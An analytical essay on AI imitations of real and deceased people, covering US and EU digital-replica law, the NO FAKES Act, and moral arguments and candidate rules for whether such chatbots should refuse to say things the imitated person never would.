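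AB 2602 comes closest to regulating what a replica does, because it concerns how precisely a contract must describe the replica's uses. A court won't enforce a contract term if it lets a replica replace work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. An actor with a lawyer can therefore still sign a vague term. The statute doesn't define "reasonably specific". A term that allowed "any use in any medium" would presumably fail, and one that allowed "a chatbot that answers school pupils' questions about chemistry" would probably pass.

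A vague term can also survive if the replica's uses fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. That phrase refers to the character of a performance, so it doesn't require the replica to be faithful to the person. For example, a replica could preserve the fundamental character of a pacifist's lecture on gyroscopes while delivering it to a weapons maker's sales staff, which she would have refused to do. The description of uses would protect her better, because it gives her a chance to notice "sales training" and cross it out. New York passed a similar rule on contracts in 2024.

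AB 1836 lets heirs recover at least $10,000 for an unauthorised replica of a dead person whose identity has commercial value. It exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, even if they are partly fictionalised, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. A clearly fictionalised biographical film could therefore show a replica of a dead pacifist accepting an arms company's money.

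Liability under New York's law on dead performers originally depended on deception as well as permission. Someone who used an unauthorised replica in a scripted film could avoid liability by stating prominently that it was unauthorised. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 put more weight on the consent of heirs. States also protect people for different periods after death. The invented scientist died in 1985, so California's 70-year term is still running, but New York's 40-year term would have ended in 2025.

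### Labels in Europe

The European Union's AI Act focuses instead on preventing deception. Under transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a "deep fake", meaning images, audio or video of a real person that would falsely appear authentic, generally has to disclose that AI was used. The duty is lighter for works that are clearly artistic, satirical or fictional.

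The definition of a deep fake doesn't include text. A separate rule covers AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, but it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A chatbot imitating the scientist could praise weapons makers without breaking these rules if it introduced itself as an AI.

Denmark's government has gone further and proposed to protect people's faces and voices through copyright law. Angwin praised the idea in her essay and said she would happily copyright herself. Rothman doubts that copyright is a good model, because a name or an identity is not a creative work, and the copyright in a recording often belongs to someone other than the person recorded.

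### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no general federal law on digital replicas. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties reintroduced a bill to create one on May 20, 2026. As introduced, the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone, famous or not, a property right to authorise realistic replicas of their voice or visual likeness. People could sue anyone who knowingly published an unauthorised replica, or who offered a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Companies would not be liable merely for selling general-purpose tools that customers could use to make replicas.

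A text-only chatbot would fall outside the bill, however convincing its writing, so the bill might not have helped Angwin, as Rothman points out. Rothman describes Angwin as a supporter of the bill. But Angwin complains that the proposals so far, including this one, are too narrow, in a passage from the essay that FlowingData (2026) quotes.

Under the bill, a living adult could license a replica for at most ten years, and the signed licence would have to include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", a phrase also found in California's law. A licence for somebody under 18 could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval. A separate clause on licences granted by heirs after a person's death mentions only a signed document. Heirs might therefore be able to license a replica without describing its intended uses, which the person could not have done while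 alive.

The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a maximum of 70 years, if they showed that they had authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Rothman, whom Authors Alliance quotes, warned that an earlier draft with similar terms would "incentivize and, in some instances, force the commercialization of the dead". If the scientist had died last year, her heirs could keep the right past the first ten years by licensing her voice for advertisements, but would lose it at that point if they had turned down every offer because she would have hated them all.

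People who died long ago would probably have no rights under the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee adopted an amendment that sets out how to register rights for people who died in the ten years before the bill becomes law. That would leave out the scientist and Martin Luther King Jr., though OpenAI did block videos of King at his estate's request.

The exceptions for news, biography, criticism, satire and parody resemble California's, and brief or trivial uses would also be exempt. None of the exceptions for expressive works would apply to sexually explicit replicas. Nonprofit schools and universities would be exempt when they had no commercial purpose. A history teacher could therefore use a speaking replica of a dead politician without permission, and the bill would not require the replica's words to match the politician's opinions.

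### The vote and the argument over free speech

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Manfredi (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, calls the vote unanimous, but Roll Call reports that four senators, Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. The committee replaced the original text with an amended version, and the bill went onto the Senate's calendar on June 24. In late August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action, so the full Senate had not voted by then.

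Senator Chris Coons, the main sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, argues that everyone should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness, now that AI can "make it look like we said things we never said". A fidelity limit would also address this harm. Coons's remedy is a right to refuse permission, and a court can check for signed permission far more easily than it can assess a person's character. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures in support of the bill. TikTok and YouTube also back it, and TikTok says it would provide a clear federal standard. The bill would override future state laws on digital replicas, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

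The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wants Congress to reject the bill. Its *NO FAKES Act One Pager* (2025) accepts that deceptive replicas can do real harm, for example by making the public think that someone has endorsed a product. The group's main objection is to the procedure for removing them. To be sure of avoiding liability, a website that received a complaint would have to take the replica down quickly and look for further copies. If it left a video up because it judged it to be parody, it could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work if a court disagreed, but it would risk almost nothing by deleting lawful parody.

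Roll Call says the penalties apply to platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove replicas, so they may worry a careful company less. Platforms would still have an incentive to remove everything on request, because that is safer than using their judgement. The bill lets users object to a removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that the platform would restore the material about two weeks later unless the person who complained went to court. A joke about a televised debate may no longer matter by then. Users who knowingly misrepresented their case in an objection would risk at least $25,000, which could also deter some who were in the right.

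EFF also objects that the people the bill is meant to help might sign away the right, since it can be licensed. A film extra might do so in a routine release, or an ordinary user by accepting a website's terms. Rothman shares this worry. The ten-year limit and the required description of uses reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a studio can still require every extra to sign a long, specific list of uses.

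The bill as introduced covers only realistic replicas of a voice or visual likeness, so EFF overstates its scope when it describes the proposed right as covering a person's look, voice and "general style". Writing or singing in someone's style would remain lawful under the bill if nobody could mistake the result for the person's actual voice.

If Congress added a fidelity test, EFF's worry about mistaken removals would become more serious. A platform that received a complaint would have to decide whether a politician would ever have said the words in a video, as well as whether the politician had agreed to the video. The politician would have a strong reason to deny that they would ever say the words, especially if the words were embarrassing and true to character.

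### Whether any of these rules requires a refusal

None of these rules requires a model to refuse to say something just because the person it imitates would never say it. They apply to people and companies, and mostly to what they publish, advertise or sell. A recruiter who privately rehearses a difficult conversation with an imitation of a pacifist is unlikely to break any of them, whatever the imitation says.

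A company may still have good legal reasons to make its chatbot refuse some out-of-character requests. It may have promised such refusals in a licence. It may be writing advertisements, which must not invent an endorser's opinions, or producing quotations attributed to living people that somebody could publish as genuine. Refusal would reduce the risk in each case, but so would clearly labelling the text or having a person check it before release.

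If the scientist's heirs had licensed the chatbot for any lawful use, the company could probably let it write the three warm sentences. The weapons maker would run a greater risk by printing them as her opinion. But if the licence barred advertising for arms companies, the heirs could sue the company for breaking it. They would win even if somebody later found a letter in which she had praised the weapons maker.

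## The moral arguments for and against a fidelity limit

Even if it is legal for the scientist's chatbot to write the three warm sentences, the company could be wrong to allow it. That depends on what the company owes to the scientist, who died in 1985, and to the people who read what the chatbot writes in her voice.

### Misrepresenting someone without harming them

One argument for a fidelity limit doesn't require anybody to suffer:

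1. Attributing to someone a view they rejected wrongs them, even if it leaves nobody worse off.
2. A chatbot that praises the weapons maker in the scientist's voice attributes to her a view she rejected.
3. Therefore, the praise wrongs her, and the company should prevent it.

The case of Eva Kor makes the first premise plausible. Kor and her twin sister survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz. In 1995 she returned and signed a document in which she forgave all Nazis in her own name, a decision other survivors still find controversial. In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, an ethical analysis of AI imitations of Holocaust survivors, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) imagine an imitation of Kor that dwells on anger and sorrow instead. Anger would not discredit a survivor, but the imitation would leave out the belief Kor was best known for. They add that an imitation that spoke only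 of forgiveness would be a caricature. A limit applied to individual sentences might not prevent either mistake, since Kor did express anger and could have said every sentence in both imitations.

A critic can reply that the wrong lies in attributing the words to her, not in writing them. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, calls it counterfeiting to present a model's output as a quotation or paraphrase of a real person's position. Open parody and private rehearsal don't present the output that way, so the argument supports a limit only where people will take the words as hers, as readers of the brochure might.

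### Authority over one's own name

A different argument starts from who may speak for whom:

1. People are entitled to decide what others say on their behalf.
2. The scientist's chatbot speaks on her behalf.
3. Nobody can ask her what it may say, and her convictions are the best guide to what she would have allowed.
4. Therefore, the chatbot should say nothing that conflicts with her convictions.

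However, authority mainly supports a requirement of consent. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, which draws on *Star Trek* episodes about simulated colleagues, proposes a right based on a person's autonomy and authority. Even a perfectly faithful imitation could violate that right. A living person can also use that authority to permit words they would never say, as Jake Paul did when he let Sora users play with his likeness.

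The researchers who trained a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings gave him this kind of authority. Strasser, one of the researchers, reports that they asked his permission first and agreed that he would have the final say on who could use the model and which outputs they published. They also labelled its outputs as machine-generated. Dennett could have rejected an answer because he disagreed with it, or let them publish it because the mistake was interesting. He didn't need a fidelity limit as long as he could read the answers himself.

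Dennett died in April 2024, so he can't approve new answers from a model that imitates him. Even a living person can't approve every line of a chatbot that talks to thousands of people at once. In both cases, a fidelity limit substitutes for the person's approval, so it should give way to any instruction the person gave, including one to allow jokes at their expense.

### Interests that outlast a life

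The scientist will never read the brochure. Some philosophers think it could harm her anyway:

1. People have interests in things they will never experience, such as what strangers think of them.
2. Events after a person's death can set back those interests.
3. The scientist had an interest in not becoming a mouthpiece for the arms industry.
4. Therefore, the brochure can harm her, although she is dead.

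Joel Feinberg defended such interests in *Harm to Others* (1984). A slander can damage a woman's reputation without her ever hearing of it, and if her ignorance doesn't prevent the harm while she is alive, it is unclear why her death should. George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the person harmed is the person as she was when alive. If the world ended during the next president's term, that would make it true today that the current president is the second to last, without causing any change in the past. In the same way, a brochure printed now could make it true that when the scientist turned down military grants, she was building a reputation that an arms company would later exploit.

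Some recent work on AI relies on similar interests. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an imitation could finish a letter of advice that a dying parent meant a child to read at 18. This can fulfil the parent's goal even if the parent never experiences it. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that an imitation might achieve some of the aims of a longer life without literally extending the person's existence. But if an imitation can fulfil a person's goals in this way, it can also defeat them, for example by giving the child advice the parent would have hated.

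Ernest Partridge had already rejected posthumous interests in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981). He argued that nobody remains after death to have an interest, but that the living still have reason to keep commitments to the dead. Anyone who makes a will benefits from living in a society that honours wills. On this view, the brochure can't harm the scientist, but a living pacifist who reads it has reason to worry about how her own name will be used after she dies.

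Partridge's position is enough to justify honouring limits that people set before they die. It offers less support for limits that a company infers from old letters, because the living gain most from a promise they can rely on. Even people who accept duties to the dead disagree about what those duties require. *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* reports on 69 interviews about recreating the dead. Respect for the dignity of the deceased emerged as one principle, but there was little agreement among the interviewees on which rules to adopt.

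### Users who believe the imitation

The last argument for a limit concerns the living:

1. Users treat an imitation's answers as evidence of what the person thought.
2. An out-of-character answer is false evidence.
3. A company should not give false evidence to people it has invited to rely on it.
4. Therefore, the company should block out-of-character answers.

There is good evidence that people rely on imitations. In Herbold and colleagues' experiment, participants found invented answers more authentic than real ones. NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025) reports that the judge who watched the AI video of Christopher Pelkey said, "I feel that that was genuine". The article also describes an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His family had it argue for tougher gun laws in an interview with the journalist Jim Acosta, and his father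 called it an advocacy tool. A viewer who knows all this can still count Joaquin's supposed opinion as a reason to support the laws.

But an answer can mislead users without being out of character. Suppose someone asks the scientist's chatbot about the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it expresses enthusiastic support. She might well have supported the treaty, but a user who then writes that she did is wrong, because she died 32 years before it was adopted. Telling users which answers rest on her own words and which are guesses would help more than a fidelity limit. The limit adds protection mainly where that information won't reach the audience, as in a printed brochure or a short clip.

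An imitation can also take advantage of its users while staying in character. Alex Quinn, who runs the parent company of StoryFile, asked NPR, "Why the hell would I want my grandma to say anything that's not authentic?" But he was interested in having avatars ask people about their favourite athletes and which jerseys they might like, to benefit advertisers. Many real grandmothers ask about their grandchildren's favourite athletes, so a fidelity limit would allow the question even though its purpose was market research.

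### Invented words in Holocaust testimony

False evidence does more damage when the person's words are a historical source. In 2016 Kor recorded answers for *Dimensions in Testimony*, a project that lets people question survivors on video. She died in 2019, but people can still ask her recording questions. The system plays the closest recorded answer. If it finds none, it plays a clip in which Kor asks the person to rephrase the question or says she has no comment. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a more advanced version in which a generative model would rephrase her testimony and answer new questions, with a synthetic voice and video.

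Suppose a pupil asks this imitation what people talked about during Kor's 70-hour journey to Auschwitz, and the model makes up a plausible conversation. A limit based on Kor's convictions would allow this, because she had no objection to describing the journey. But the pupil couldn't distinguish the invented conversation from testimony Kor actually gave.

The risk is realistic, since Kozlovski and Makhortykh cite research in which language models invented eyewitness accounts of the Holocaust without being asked. They worry that such errors would make people trust genuine survivors less, and count Holocaust denial among the wider dangers. Archives have traditionally committed to not altering testimony at all. Because models tend to give typical answers, an imitation of Kor might gradually start expressing the views of survivors who didn't forgive.

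Testimony therefore needs a stricter rule than a fidelity limit. Anything the imitation presents as the survivor's memory must come from the survivor. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest letting it say "I" when it quotes her and adding a disclaimer to everything else. Their sample disclaimer begins "Although I did not work as a Sonderkommando" (a prisoner the Nazis forced to work at the gas chambers). Even this attributes a new sentence to her. They also mention referring to the survivor in the third person ("Eva believed"), which would make conversations less immersive. This seems safer, because removing a disclaimer from a clip of the conversation is easier than changing "she" to "I".

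The same caution applies to opinions. Kor forgave the Nazis, but that doesn't show what she would have said about the Rwandan genocide, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh think an imitation that guessed could harm her agency. They also discuss a chatbot of Anne Frank made for schools. When a user asked about blame for her death, it replied, "Instead of focusing on blame, let's remember the importance of learning from the past." Frank never had the chance to comment on who was responsible for her death, and in her voice the reply sounds like absolution, even though some teachers might say the same thing to a class.

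### What the model doesn't know

The most practical objection to a fidelity limit is that models can't apply it:

1. A company should attribute a refusal to someone only if it has good evidence that they would have refused.
2. On most subjects, a model's prediction is not good evidence.
3. Therefore, on most subjects, the company should not have its chatbot refuse in the person's name.

Digital twins correlate only weakly with the people they imitate, so the second premise is hard to deny. But a supporter of the limit can accept the whole argument and still defend a limit on well-documented convictions.

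If the model can't tell whether the woman it is imitating would have recommended an electric bicycle, it has no basis for either recommending one or refusing to in her voice, so it should step out of the role.

### Changes of mind and the Dennett model

Another objection applies even to well-documented convictions:

1. People revise their opinions, and the dead would have revised some of theirs had they lived.
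2. A limit based on the record blocks opinions that conflict with the record.
3. Therefore, the limit holds people to opinions they might have given up.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from their model of him, without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

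| Participants | Number | Chose Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on his work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | Close to the 20% expected from guessing |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. According to Strasser, a plagiarism checker found only 5% similarity between the model's answers and a collection of texts that included Dennett's works, so the model wasn't simply copying him.

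One question was whether a robot could have beliefs. Only five of the 25 experts picked Dennett's real answer, the number expected from guessing. His answer seemed to conflict with his early work. If these experts had been checking a chatbot's drafts against that work, they might have rejected an answer he had just given. The experiment doesn't prove that they would have, because they could have found another answer more likely without thinking that Dennett would never give this one. But it shows that even specialists can fail to recognize what someone would say after his views have changed.

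Still, only Dennett could supply the evidence that his views had changed. Predictions about how philosophers tend to develop couldn't provide it. The same is true of the scientist. She might have given up pacifism if she had lived another 20 years, but a chatbot that gives it up for her is presenting a guess by its developer or its model. The objection does little to justify letting the chatbot write the brochure, but it is a good reason to let later statements override earlier ones, to let living people change their own limits, and to tell users that her views date from 1985 or before.

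### Satire, criticism and teaching

Out-of-character speech can be valuable because it is out of character:

1. Satire, criticism and teaching sometimes depend on having a real person say what they would never say.
2. A general fidelity limit would forbid this.
3. Therefore, a general fidelity limit would prevent some valuable speech.

A satirist might have an imitation of a minister state openly the effects of a policy on the poor that the real minister describes only in euphemisms. A philosophy teacher might have an imitation of John Stuart Mill, the Victorian defender of liberty, argue for tyranny and ask students to find where it contradicts his books. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discuss a similar imitation of Mill. They think making it would show a lack of ethical sensitivity and that a virtuous person would prefer not to, but that it probably isn't strictly wrong so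 long after his death. They seem to have in mind someone who distorts Mill for no good reason, whereas the teacher has a good reason.

This argument rules out a fidelity limit on every imitation, but not a limit on only those a company presents as accurate. The law makes a similar exception for parody. A teacher who wants a tyrannical Mill can say so in the prompt, and the students then know that the imitation isn't meant to be accurate.

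### Estates and unwelcome facts

Heirs don't always want the whole truth about the person to come out:

1. Someone has to decide what is out of character, and for a licensed imitation, this will often be the estate.
2. Estates usually benefit from a flattering picture of the person.
3. Therefore, an estate can use a fidelity limit to hide unflattering facts.

Suppose the scientist's letters show that in 1951 she helped get a rival dismissed over his politics. A student asks her chatbot about it, and the heirs insist that she would never have admitted it. They may be right, since people often deny or avoid discussing the worst things they have done. So the limit could hide the truth even if the heirs applied it honestly.

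The company can avoid this by limiting only what the chatbot says as the scientist. The chatbot can then step out of the role and tell the student what the letters show. The company should also judge the scientist's character by documents instead of the heirs' word, and let outsiders challenge its decisions with their own documents.

Without a fidelity limit, though, an imitation can flatter the person it imitates just as badly. Kozlovski and Makhortykh object to a regretful chatbot of Himmler because it portrayed an active perpetrator as a negligent leader. A limit based on the historical record would stop the chatbot from expressing that regret. The argument about estates is therefore a reason to keep heirs from controlling the limit, but it gives little reason to have no limit.

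### What a refusal suggests about the other answers

The chatbot's refusals could also change how users understand everything else it says:

1. If the chatbot refuses some requests because the scientist would have, users will infer that she would have stood by the answers it does give.
2. The company has not checked most of those answers.
3. Therefore, the limit gives unchecked answers credibility they don't deserve.

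Strasser warns that people who don't know an author's work well may assume that everything a model trained on it produces reflects the author's views. Visible refusals could strengthen this assumption. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a similar effect with news: putting warnings on some false headlines made people think that false headlines without warnings were more accurate.

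The effect could cancel out the benefit of a limit. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 requests asked for something the scientist would never have said, and a detector that examined only the arms trade left 11 of them unrefused. Suppose that without the limit, users would believe half of the out-of-character answers, and that with it they would believe 90%. The number of false beliefs would then be

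20 × 0.5 = 10 without the limit,

11 × 0.9 = 9.9 with it.

The limit would have stopped nearly half of the bad answers but prevented almost no false beliefs. It reduces false beliefs only if it raises trust by a factor of less than 20/11, or about 1.8. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much refusals raise trust in an imitation. A rise as large as the one assumed here may be unlikely.

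When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the unmarked ones no longer gained credibility from the warnings, because people could see that nobody had checked them. If the scientist's chatbot likewise marked the answers that rest on her own words, users would have less reason to treat an unmarked answer as something she approved.

### Danaher and Nyholm's principle

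Danaher and Nyholm proposed a general test for imitations, the "minimally viable permissibility principle", with conditions they wanted people with very different moral views to be able to accept. Kozlovski and Makhortykh divide the principle into five conditions, which the next table applies to the scientist's chatbot.

| Condition | What it asks | The scientist's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did the person give informed consent to the creation and continuing use of the imitation? | No, only her heirs agreed |
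| Positive value | Does it do at least a little good? | Yes, for example by teaching chemistry |
| Transparency | Do people know that they are dealing with an imitation? | Users do, but the brochure's readers may not |
| Harm mitigation | Has anyone taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks? | This depends on what the company does about misrepresentation |
| Authentic presence | Is this a situation that doesn't call for the real person? | Yes for a chemistry lesson, arguably no for an endorsement |

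The last condition mainly concerns situations such as talking to one's spouse after work, where sending an imitation would defeat the purpose. An endorsement may be another, because a famous pacifist's praise is worth something to the weapons maker only if she really gives it.

The logic of the principle matters here. It has the form

consent + value + transparency + mitigation + no need for the real person → permissible,

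and the arrow goes only one way. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* presents the conditions as something close to a baseline checklist, so that nobody may duplicate a person without authorisation. But Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five is enough. An imitation that fails one of them might still be permissible for some other reason.

None of the five conditions concerns accuracy. A living comedian could agree to a clearly labelled imitation that says ridiculous things, and that imitation could meet all five. The principle therefore doesn't imply a general fidelity limit, and it is inconsistent with any limit that would forbid this imitation.

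The principle generally requires consent and disclosure, but its condition on harm can also require a fidelity limit where these would still leave a serious risk of misrepresentation. Danaher and Nyholm list faulty representation among the risks of imitations, both for the person imitated and for people whom the imitation misleads. If a label deals with that risk, the company needn't do more. But the label wouldn't appear in the brochure, so refusing to write the three sentences in her name is an appropriate precaution.

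A bigger problem with the scientist's chatbot is that she never consented to it. Danaher and Nyholm favour a period in which nobody may imitate a person who died without consenting, and they mention the 70 years that copyright often lasts after death. They allow exceptions, such as research on public figures. A 70-year period would last until 2055 in her case. They would then object to the whole chatbot, even if it refused the brochure.

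Kozlovski and Makhortykh find the principle harder to satisfy for survivors. They think an imitation could meet the conditions on value, transparency and authentic presence, but that meeting those on consent and harm mitigation would take substantial effort. They also consider "minimal" value too low a standard for testimony about genocide and prefer to ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They doubt that anyone can give informed consent to an imitation whose answers nobody can predict. A fidelity limit could help, because a survivor who knows that the imitation will never go beyond her testimony has a much better idea of what she is agreeing to.

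### Where an international group agrees

More than twenty researchers, including Nyholm, Kozlovski, Voinea and Eric Schwitzgebel, have since tried to find common ground. *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025) explains that they developed their position through a meeting in Singapore in September 2025. The subtitle of that first version called it "an International Ethical Consensus", while the published version, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026), more modestly says "towards an international consensus".

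The group agrees that people should treat imitations as tools for specific contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. The main considerations in its framework are harm and proportionality, supported by four values: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Authenticity is the closest of these to fidelity, but it is only one of the four supporting values, so the framework doesn't amount to a ban on out-of-character speech.

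The framework lets the weight of each value vary between domains such as medicine, education, memorials and entertainment, so two members could accept every value on the list and still disagree about the brochure. Members had also taken different positions in earlier work. Nyholm, writing with Danaher, thought that a very small benefit could satisfy their condition on value, while Kozlovski, writing with Makhortykh, thought that this standard was too low for an imitation of a Holocaust survivor.

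Fidelity should probably count most in medicine. Voinea and colleagues suggest that an imitation of a patient who can no longer decide could help relatives work out which treatment the patient would choose. A parody would be useless to them, and the patient's permission to be imitated wouldn't make a wrong answer any safer. If the imitation accepts an operation the patient would have refused, the relatives may agree to it and the patient will have the surgery.

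## Four possible rules applied to the same cases

A company that uses a model to imitate people for several purposes needs a rule that works for all of them. A rule strict enough to protect the patient's relatives from a wrong answer could ruin a parody. Four rules cover most positions people take, and general policy applies under each.

1. The *policy-only rule*: write anything that general policy allows.
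2. The *prediction rule*: also refuse whatever the model judges that the person would never say.
3. The *evidence rule*: where someone presents the imitation as speaking for the person, refuse what the person or an authorised representative has ruled out, and what a clear record contradicts. Elsewhere, follow general policy alone.
4. The *labelling rule*: answer, but mark anything that departs from the record as invented.

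Let P again be the outputs that general policy allows, N those the model judges the person would never say, R those the person or a representative has ruled out, and C those a clear record contradicts. With a backslash meaning "except", the model may write

P under the policy-only and labelling rules,

P \ N under the prediction rule,

P \ (R ∪ C) under the evidence rule, where the imitation speaks for the person.

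N is the model's own guess, so it can change whenever the company updates the model. R and C depend on instructions and documents that other people can read and dispute.

An imitation speaks for someone if its audience could reasonably take the words as that person's own. A record is clear if it plainly settles the point, as the scientist's forty interviews settle what she thought of weapons research. An answer departs from the record if it contains an opinion, memory or decision that the record doesn't support, even if nothing in the record contradicts it.

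### Five requests and five tempting replies

Each case below pairs a request with a reply that an obliging model might draft. All the people except Thomas Jefferson are invented.

- The weapons maker asks the scientist's licensed chatbot for three warm sentences, and the draft supplies them. Her heirs have given no instructions about advertising.
- A comedian asks for an openly satirical sketch in which a serving finance minister thanks the poor for paying for a tax cut. The minister would never say so.
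- A pupil asks a classroom Jefferson about slavery. The draft has him reply that he came to see it as wrong and freed everyone he held.
- An employee rehearses asking her manager for a rise. She has told the model that he turns down every first request, but the draft has him agree at once.
- A father's will leaves his workshop to whichever of his two children "will use it", and both say they will. The daughter, who built a chatbot from his messages, asks it whether he meant her. The draft says yes.

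The next table assumes that the model makes no mistakes in applying each rule.

| Case | Policy only | Prediction | Evidence | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Praises the firm | Refuses | Refuses | Praises the firm, marked as invented |
| Minister | Writes the sketch | Refuses | Writes the sketch | Writes the sketch, marked as invented |
| Jefferson | Says he freed everyone | Blocks the claim | Blocks the claim | Says he freed everyone, marked as invented |
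| Manager | Agrees to the rise | Blocks the easy yes | Agrees to the rise | Agrees, marked as invented |
| Father | Says yes | Says yes | Says yes, unless he or his executor ruled the subject out | Says yes, marked as invented |

### The scientist and the minister

The prediction and evidence rules both protect the scientist, even if her heirs approve the brochure for a fee. Under the evidence rule, her heirs can add to the chatbot's refusals but can't remove those based on her own record. A living person has more freedom because any permission they give becomes part of their record.

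The labelling rule doesn't protect the scientist, because the brochure won't include the label. For the minister, a title at the top of the sketch is enough.

The prediction rule would forbid the joke itself. Løvlie (2026) describes a harmless example of the same problem in *If These Walls Could Talk*, a study of museum chatbots. Løvlie asked a chatbot playing a mummified Egyptian cat to talk like a pirate, and it replied that it was far too dignified. The chatbot stayed in character, but it turned down a visitor who only wanted to play. Løvlie thinks museums could go further and offer satirical chatbots of people now in power, if their politics and funders allow it.

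Under the evidence rule, the model has to judge correctly that the sketch is satire. If someone asks for "satire" but wants a realistic clip with no title and no joke, the model should treat the clip as speaking for her.

### Jefferson in the classroom

SchoolAI's *Thomas Jefferson* already lets students talk with a simulated Jefferson about his contributions to Virginia. A falsely flattering reply is also realistic. According to Futurism, an early app called Historical Figures presented Andrew Jackson, who owned almost 100 slaves, as a champion of racial equality.

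Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life and freed fewer than a dozen. This clear record contradicts the draft, so the evidence rule blocks it. The labelling rule would let the chatbot tell a pupil something false about history and then label it as invented.

The evidence rule applies only to what the chatbot says, not to what it leaves out. Jefferson condemned slavery in writing several times. A chatbot imitating him could repeat those passages without contradicting the record, yet never mention that in 1814 he urged his neighbour Edward Coles not to free the people Coles enslaved. A teacher who wants both facts in the lesson has to ask for them in the instructions.

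The rules also differ when a pupil asks about Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman whose children most historians believe Jefferson fathered. He left no record of acknowledging it. Under the prediction rule, the chatbot might refuse to discuss her in his voice, and the pupil could take the refusal as a denial. The evidence rule would let the chatbot invent a confession, because his silence doesn't contradict one. Under either rule, the chatbot would do better to step out of the role and explain what historians have concluded and why.

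Whoever assembles the record strongly influences this lesson. A school technology director told Education Week (2023) that such chatbots could reflect their creators' biases, and the article gives the example of a James Madison programmed by a left-leaning Democrat. Even an honest archive can be lopsided. Wang and colleagues, who built the Roosevelt exhibit, warn that a collection centred on one man's letters over-represents his views and those of his correspondents. Jefferson's papers, for example, contain few letters by the people he enslaved.

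SchoolAI has said it is working with educators and historians on specific guidelines for figures connected with slavery, the Holocaust and other atrocities. EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024) reports a worry that students who talk to chatbots will spend less time with primary sources. Quoting and linking to the documents would also help with this.

### The living manager

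The prediction rule works best in the rehearsal. It only stops the model from agreeing too easily, so the employee can keep practicing with a manager who says no. The evidence rule does nothing here, because nobody presents a private rehearsal as speaking for the manager. Under that rule, the employee could leave feeling well prepared and then get a very different answer from the real manager the next morning.

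Research on generic roles suggests this danger is real. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), researchers practised interviews on simulated participants, and several found the answers too complete. One said the answers covered everything she wanted to hear, so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions, whereas real people reveal things "bit by bit". Some worried such smooth answers could hide weaknesses in their questions.

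Some developers avoid imitating any particular person. *Conversation Coach* (2026) presents a tool that plays an employee while a manager practises an annual review. The simulated employee has one of three personality types, such as "Passive/Conflict Avoidant", and reacts by becoming defensive, withdrawn or distressed. But users may want something closer to their own situation. In *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), participants who had taken communication training said that set role-plays could feel sterile, and they wanted realistic scenarios. The tool in that study lets users write their own scenarios.

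Once the employee describes her actual manager, the prediction rule is only as accurate as her description, because the model has no other evidence about him and he isn't there to correct her. If she resents him, she may make him sound like a bully and spend an hour practising against one.

The labelling rule could help with this if the labels come at the end. The model might note that it took the manager's temper from her account and invented his remark about the budget. Labels in the middle would interrupt the practice and violate the instruction in *Conversation Coach*'s prompt never to break character.

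### The disputed inheritance

None of the rules reliably stops the father's chatbot from settling the dispute. An affectionate father might well have said yes to his daughter, so the model has no reason to judge that he never would. He might equally have said yes to his son. The answer is consistent with his character, but nothing in the record supports it.

The chatbot's answer can't change the will, but it could persuade the son to give way. People can take such replies very personally. In *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots of the dead, one user said, "It felt like she was forgiving me." *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that these chatbots may feel real because of emotional fit rather than perfect accuracy. A warm yes would fit the daughter's hopes, so she might not ask where it came from.

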